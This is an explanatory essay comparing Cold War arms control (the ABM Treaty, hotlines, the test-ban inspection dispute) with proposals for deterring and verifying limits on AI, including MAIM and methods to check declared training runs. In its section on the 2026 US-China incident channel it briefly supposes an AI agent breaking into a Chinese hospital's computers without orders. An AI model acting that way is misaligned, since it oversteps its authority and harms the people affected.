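Imagine two countries with 1,000 warheads each. A surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's warheads, but the remaining 200 would be enough to deter the attack. Country A then builds a defence that can stop 150 warheads. If A attacked first, Country B could now expect to land only 50 warheads in return, and it has to worry that A's leaders might accept that much damage.

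B can respond by building more warheads. To land 200 when A's defence can stop 150, it needs 350 to survive a first strike by A. Only a fifth of its force would survive, so it needs 1,750 in total, 750 more than before. If B struck first with its whole force, 1,600 warheads would get through, compared with 1,000 before A had any defence.

The defence also makes a crisis more dangerous before B has time to build anything. Without it, B could land 1,000 warheads by striking first and 200 by waiting to be attacked, a ratio of five to one. With the defence, B could land 850 or 50, a ratio of seventeen to one, so it has much more reason to strike first. A also has more reason to strike first, because its defence can stop most of the warheads that survive its strike but only a small share of a full attack.

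Real defences are less predictable than this one, but the uncertainty probably makes the problem worse. B has to plan for the defence working as well as A hopes, while A cannot count on it. Both can end up less safe, even if A only wanted to protect its cities.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missile defences in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union had started building one around Moscow. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such systems would only lead each side to build more missiles. Kosygin objected that defences saved lives, while offensive weapons killed people. In a speech that September, McNamara made the same argument publicly but, under pressure from Congress and the military, also announced a small American missile defence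 against China.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, together with the SALT I freeze on missile launchers. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences but let each side defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It also banned testing systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States defended silos in North Dakota, but closed that site in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

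Experts developed the idea that defence could be dangerous and spent a decade persuading officials in both governments. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that organised "epistemic communities", networks of experts with a shared understanding of a problem, can help bring about arms control. In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler had traced the ABM Treaty to such a network. American physicists and strategists worked out the argument against defence around 1960 at RAND and in seminars at Harvard and MIT. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, became President Kennedy's science adviser. Others took the argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957.

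Soviet scientists were sceptical at first, but in 1967 the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov urged his government to accept the American proposal for a joint halt to missile defences. In 1968 the American physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how cheap decoys could fool the interceptors. The following year the Senate came within one vote of stopping President Nixon's missile defence programme.

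The experts' case for limiting missile defence was easier to make because interceptors were expensive and unreliable. Both governments were giving up something that might not have worked, and the Soviet Union also wanted to stop the Americans from developing a better system. Some prominent scientists, including Edward Teller, argued for missile defence throughout. The network probably contributed most by giving two hostile governments the same reason to limit it.

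The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted for 30 years. It kept either side from hoping to shield itself from retaliation, though it did not hold down the number of warheads. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists or hostile states that had a few missiles. The United States left in June 2002.

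Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. In 2018 President Putin presented Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile as an answer to American missile defence. The Cold War build-up did not immediately resume, partly because the United States had deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles by 2017, far too few to stop a Russian attack. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield for the whole country, which brings back the problem the treaty was meant to solve.

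### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a similar kind of deterrence for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have reason to behave this way, and want them to do so in an orderly way, starting with small attacks that leave time to negotiate.

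MAIM relies on preventive attack, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this approach to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that retaliation would not work because a country that built AGI and kept control of it would be too dominant for anyone to strike back, while a country that lost control would ruin its rivals along with itself. Any deterrence would therefore have to work before a country built AGI.

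For that to happen, four things need to be true:

1. Each state can see what its rival's AI project is doing.
2. It can sabotage the project.
3. The rival believes that it would.
4. The threat takes effect before the project produces a decisive advantage.

David Abecassis disputes all four in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt the development of AI smarter than people. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says he thinks nuclear deterrence works partly because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack. AI, by contrast, improves gradually, and developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, so a foreign spy agency will find predicting it even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because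 a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can already see quite a lot, since security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. Their point about precision is fair, but the one about visibility is weaker. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that spying on a project is much easier than predicting what it will lead to. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will ever become superintelligent, so they could watch the decisive project closely without realising that it was decisive.

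Sabotage might also do too little. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that deterrence would slow AI development without stopping it for good.

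Hendrycks and Khoja treat MAIM as a temporary measure, which they hope will hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. They think sabotage could be quite effective in the meantime, because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and depend on a fragile supply of chips. A government could protect its data centres better, but this would take time and money away from the race.

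It is harder to believe that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" to the United States that came to nothing. A threatened government might also decide that it had nothing to lose, because, as RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman argue, a state that stops its AI project is about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating attacks would demonstrate resolve, and that ideas about acceptable behaviour change; mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930.

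A series of escalating attacks doesn't remove the trade-off between how believable a threat is and how likely the attack is to stop a project. Governments already hack each other, so a threat of cyberattack is easy to believe, but a cyberattack is the least likely to stop a project. Missile strikes might stop one, but threats of them are the hardest to believe. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

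The last difficulty is deciding how early states should act. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react, because the step from there to a decisive weapon might take days or weeks. A company could also approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months to years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. That would make deterrence more workable but give up many benefits of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep.

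Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is, assuming that the United States leads the race. Delaney sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of MAIM. The result is sensitive to these guesses, rising to 39 per cent if each is ten points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower.

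Like the ABM Treaty, MAIM requires each side to leave itself exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and that they stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. But weaker security also lets in criminals and smaller states. The United States left the ABM Treaty for a similar reason, because an agreement designed for two countries left it open to attack by others.

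Some RAND researchers prefer to build on what silos and submarines did for Cold War stability, which was to help missiles survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Their approach would make an attack less tempting, but it would also protect a government bidding for dominance. This was less of a problem with submarines, because a hidden missile does nothing until someone fires it, while a well-protected AI project keeps getting stronger.

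### The 1963 hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Governments can also make a race less dangerous through confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) says these measures generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring, and that they became prominent during the Cold War.

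The best-known hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and Khrushchev announced the final settlement over Moscow radio because diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and translators less chance to make mistakes.

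The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what the aircraft were for, so that Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean would not think the United States was joining the war.

The two navies had more frequent trouble. Their ships and aircraft followed each other closely, pointed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow the day before the ABM Treaty, required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every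 year to review violations. Serious incidents became much rarer, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement is still in force between the United States and Russia.

The agreement did not limit how many warships each side had or where they could go, which made it easy to accept. It named specific acts that a captain could recognise and avoid. A hotline sets no such rules and works only if both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

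Some Chinese researchers think these precedents offer a better model for AI than a grand bargain would. A report from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites Cold War hotlines and confidence-building measures to support taking small, practical steps with the United States.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The United States and China had little AI diplomacy to build on at the start of 2026. Their 2024 promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control took a year of diplomacy, and CNAS (2026) found that no further discussions had followed by the time Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic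 Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it.

The United States and China went further when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called the talks the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

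The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), and the two governments did not agree to any limit on developing AI. Trump also declined to regulate advanced AI further at home, saying he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

The incident channel was still vague two months later. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, and that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert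 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was unclear, for example, whether the United States would have to report an AI agent built by an American company that broke into a Chinese hospital's computers without orders, and how soon.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than nuclear weapons and goes further than Chris McGuire thought both governments would willingly go. But nobody has defined "major" or "involved", so a commander approving a list of targets in seconds might count as human involvement.

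They remained divided over chips. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no resolution of the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

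| Measure | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct line between the two capitals | When to use it |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Specific rules for ships and aircraft, with a yearly review | How many ships each could have, and where |
| AI dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Regular talks and a line for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what follows a warning |
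| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, by Bessent's account | What the words mean, and how to check |

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it makes more sense to judge the September measures as confidence-building measures than as arms control. They could reduce the risk of accidental escalation while the competition continues, but they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It argues that the next round of talks cannot deliver the constraints on both countries' AI that McGuire hopes for, or even analyst Paul Triolo's more modest idea of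 defining red lines.

Lonergan was writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent described a promise not to use AI in certain ways. If both governments confirmed it, it would be a weak kind of arms control, because it would limit the use of a weapon. Neither side could verify it, though, because a drone that chooses its own target looks the same from outside as one that a person is guiding.

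### The case for an AI détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) goes much further than a hotline and calls for a détente based on an arms control agreement that covers AI. "Détente" is the name for the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

McGuire thinks China will accept limits only once it believes it cannot catch up, while Ferguson thinks China has good reason to negotiate now because it is behind. The Soviet Union put off serious talks until it had caught up in missiles, but Ferguson considers China vulnerable to an American attack, perhaps through cyberspace, while it is behind. Ferguson cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. In June 2026, Ferguson expected the United States to have such models at least six months before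 China. Ferguson doubts that today's American leaders have the self-restraint President Truman showed during America's atomic monopoly.

A frightened China might act first instead of negotiating. Ferguson suggests it could claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and dare the United States to respond. Ferguson therefore wants the United States to hold back. The country spends more on interest than on defence, and its war with Iran has used up many of its missiles, so it would struggle to sustain an unlimited race.

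Under Ferguson's plan, the two countries would use their joint lead in AI to keep models like Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to limit the spread of the bomb in the late 1960s. AI companies would also make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

The Soviet response to the American atomic monopoly is evidence against the idea that weakness leads to negotiation. China has more to bargain with than the Soviet Union had in 1946, but that may also make it more confident of catching up. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. An agreement to keep such models from spreading might come too late, since the negotiations alone for SALT I and the ABM Treaty took two and a half years.

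## Verification: proving compliance without revealing secrets

The promises that the United States and China made about AI in 2026 include no verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement. A limit on AI models would need verification. Arms negotiations have often failed over it, sometimes when both sides would have gained from a limit.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms agreements are rare because inspections that would expose cheating also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A government that means to comply could let its rival's inspectors look wherever they like, and the rival would then notice any cheating at once without having to trust anybody. They think governments rarely offer this because someone who searches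 an air base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word.

In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while the other monitors it. In each period a secret effort costs *k*, succeeds with probability λ, and comes to the other state's notice with probability τ. Success improves the cheater's position by *G*. Keeping the agreement saves both states the cost of arming and conflict, and this saving, *S*, is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if the other state notices the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. If we ignore the small discount for future gains, cheating does not pay when

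(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must notice it at least a third of the time. If the chance is 20 per cent, they must notice it 88 per cent of the time. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Inspectors are more likely to notice cheating if they go to more places, but this also raises what the monitoring state could gain by attacking or by building weapons of its own. Suppose that state would break the agreement if it saw enough to notice cheating more than 60 per cent of the time. The two states could then limit the slower weapon but not the faster one, which requires a higher chance of detection, although they would gain from limiting either. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement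 would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on negotiations that differ widely in period, weapons and countries, including the long dispute over Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing some inspections, and American leaders took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspections because Saddam feared for his life. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. A thorough search would have covered his palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed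 were at places like these. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships because spies could easily see them being built. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, whom Britain resisted. Its stocks of war material were so low that the head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

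The INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, was negotiated in two rounds during the Cold War. In the first, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. In the second round, negotiators settled on a narrower plan in which inspectors would watch a single missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar solution for two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The missiles carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

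Comparing two rounds of the same talks is a good design because the weapons and the countries stay the same. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the rounds, and Soviet politicians overruled generals who objected to inspections. Coe and Vaynman count this as a new judgement about the risk of spying, but the Soviet Union may simply have wanted a treaty more than before. A government that doesn't want an agreement can also use spying as a respectable excuse. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending an agreement could have prevented.

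Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives another reason for the change. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a government less sure what its rival wants. A government certain that its rival will cheat has no reason to sign an agreement. If it becomes less certain, an agreement with intrusive inspections may be worth the risk. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying how far scandal and election losses had weakened President Reagan, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere.

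### Three inspections or seven

The best-known quarrel over inspections took place from 1958 to 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air or the sea can be detected by their sound, radio waves or fallout, but a deep underground explosion produces little except a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders said the inspectors would be spies.

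*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that when experts met in Geneva in 1958 for the test-ban talks, they had data from only one underground test, a small American explosion in Nevada. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could make a bomb's seismic signal up to 300 times weaker by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money working out how to evade it.

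In test ban talks in 1960, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, then agreed to two or three in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. Soviet leaders believed American officials had already hinted that three would be enough. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, one Soviet contact said they felt "hoodwinked". Kennedy suggested in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that there had been "an honest misunderstanding". In April, newspapers reported a compromise offer of about 30 inspections over seven years (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

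The number of inspections mattered because it affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that seismologists cannot explain 50 tremors in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. With three visits, the chance of catching at least one test is 1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48), or about 28 per cent. With seven visits, it is about 55 per cent.

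| Unexplained tremors in a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections | Twenty inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, of which five are tests | 28% | 55% | 93% |
| 50, of which one is a test | 6% | 14% | 40% |
| 15, of which five are tests | 74% | 98% | 100% |

These figures assume that inspectors who go to the right place always find proof, which is generous because they might have to search 200 square kilometres. But real inspectors would improve their chances by going to the most suspicious tremors first. Whether a 28 per cent chance of exposure would deter a government depends on what it would gain from the tests and lose if caught. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist.

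The bottom row of the table shows that better instruments could have caught more cheating than extra inspections. If seismologists could have ruled out enough earthquakes to leave only 15 unexplained tremors, three visits would have caught more cheating than seven without the better instruments, and fewer foreigners would have travelled around the Soviet Union. The negotiators partly understood this. In January 1963 the Americans suggested sites for automatic seismic stations in both countries, and the Soviet side handed over a list of its 73 permanent stations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

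In July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British delegation that he would not accept even one inspection. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that he compared their assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. The delegates gave up on banning underground tests and took ten days to agree on a ban covering the air, the sea and space, where each country could monitor compliance from outside the other's territory. Inspections were not the only obstacle to a full ban, since American military leaders supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground testing.

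Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Seismology improved quickly, partly because the dispute had brought it far more money. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes turned out to be mistakable for a five-kiloton explosion, though Romney had put the number in the hundreds. But the political opportunity had passed. Countries did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

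### What inspectors do

Later agreements let inspectors in but controlled what they could see. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons about AI in five international arrangements, including the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They conclude that verification is essential, and that countries will probably accept more openness about AI only as they come to see AI as more dangerous.

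Under START I, American and Russian inspectors could make routine and short-notice visits. At certain sites they stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile limited by the treaty. New START dropped the permanent presence and relied on data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. The host declared where its missiles were and how many warheads each carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The host could first cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

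Russia stopped these inspections in August 2022. In January 2023 the American government formally accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing to resume them or to attend the commission that settled disputes. Russia suspended its participation the next month. It promised to keep to the warhead limit, but American inspectors could not check that it did. The system still gave the United States some warning, because Russia could not refuse inspections without the United States knowing.

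The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and a permanent body of inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They watch countries destroy their stockpiles and visit commercial plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Because chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, inspectors can run their analysis equipment with software that identifies only chemicals on the treaty's lists and hides everything else in a sample. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

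Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up. Inspectors supervised their destruction but could not be sure of finding what Syria had kept back. International investigators found that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. Russia then protected Syria, its ally, by using its UN Security Council veto to end the investigation. In 2021 the other members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

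### Telling military from civilian use

Political scientists have since identified two features of a technology that affect how hard it is to verify compliance: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply armed forces and the economy have integrated the technology into their other work. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. When the technology is deeply integrated, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

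| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely used is it? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Few uses | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Many uses for ships | Limits that spies could check |
| Nuclear technology | Often not | Few uses | Intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | Often not | Few military uses, many civilian ones | Inspections that protect trade secrets |
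| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Rarely | Many uses | A ban on weapons, without inspections |
| AI | Rarely | Many uses | Promises about use, without inspections |

The researchers classified 24 weapon technologies and put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970 in the most difficult group, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread. Governments reached only one agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In talks about banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans called it a civilian vehicle, but a spacecraft built to repair satellites could also be used to destroy them. The researchers expect AI to belong in this group too, and suggest that governments limit how they use AI rather than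 what they build, although others could then object only after the harm was done.

The classification depends on judgement, and a technology's classification can change over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same pads, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos and its space rockets looked different from them, which made SALT I easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I. Both changes probably helped, since satellite photographs are more useful when the two kinds of rocket look different.

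Governments could also make AI easier to monitor, for example by requiring companies to carry out their largest training runs at registered sites that do nothing else. They could avoid having to tell military from civilian uses by applying the same rule to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea for the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles to make armies easier to limit. That would have cost their economies far too much. Requiring companies to report large training runs would cost much less, because they could continue training.

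### Methods for checking an AI agreement

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes three general ways to verify limits on military AI. Countries could allow intrusive inspections, restrict computing hardware, or limit physical features that outsiders can see, such as a drone's size or payload. Most proposals for frontier AI focus on hardware, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Engineers have shown that parts of hardware verification could work, but no two governments have agreed to use it to check on each other.

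| Method | What people have demonstrated | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres | Estimates of size from satellite images and building permits | Ruling out small or disguised sites |
| Chip inventories | Sales records, and software that estimates which country a chip is in | A complete count that rivals trust |
| Records of training runs | Checks on small models | Checks on frontier models that reveal no secrets |
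| Inspections of data centres | Ordinary security and safety audits | Visits by a rival's inspectors |
| Hardware that reports its own use | Chips that sign statements about their identity and software | Signed reports of all computing, secure against the chip's owner |

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of the biggest ones from satellite photographs of their cooling equipment. An inventory of chips would have to be nearly complete. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so about 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months. The four largest American cloud companies bought about 1.3 million chips of that generation in 2024, and a cheat would need to hide the equivalent of 2.5 per cent of those. If governments lowered the limit to 10^25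 operations to keep up with better training methods, compliance would be harder to verify, because about 3,200 hidden chips would be enough to break it.

Inspectors need to find out what the chips they know about were used for. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it and check whether the fingerprints matched. That year Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud tested a method of checking training records on small language models and detected all the known ways of faking such records.

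Sampling training records would be much easier than sampling earthquakes was. If 20 of a record's 1,000 segments were false, inspectors who repeated 100 segments at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false one, and they would need computers rather than expeditions to Siberia. But they could sample only work done on chips that the developer had declared. The record also contains the company's training data and methods, which it would want to keep from a rival.

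Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are a possible answer. They let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but they are still far too slow for training frontier models. In 2024, researchers needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Frontier models have many thousands of times as many parameters, and training them takes a huge number of steps.

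Nvidia's recent AI chips can also use a secret key built into the hardware to sign a statement confirming which chip it is and what low-level software it is running. Companies use this process, called attestation, to reassure customers who rent computers from them. Under an AI agreement, however, the chip's owner might be the one trying to cheat, with a government's help and plenty of time alone with the machine. In October 2025, researchers showed that they could steal attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and could use them to undermine Nvidia's system as well. Inspectors would therefore still need access to the machines, to seal them or watch them.

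Fujimoto and Benz raise a more basic difficulty. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but no comparable measurement exists for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm. A perfect record of computing use would show how large a training run was, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous.

### Declared training runs

Daley examines whether these methods could support a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would tell the other in advance about any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on certain chips. They could train whatever they liked, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation. With this warning, neither government would have to assume the worst or rush into an emergency programme of its own.

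National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive limited reports from them and check these against chip inventories and other monitoring. If something did not match, the secretariat could ask for controlled access to a site. Daley also wants the two governments to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what would follow, something the test-ban negotiators never managed.

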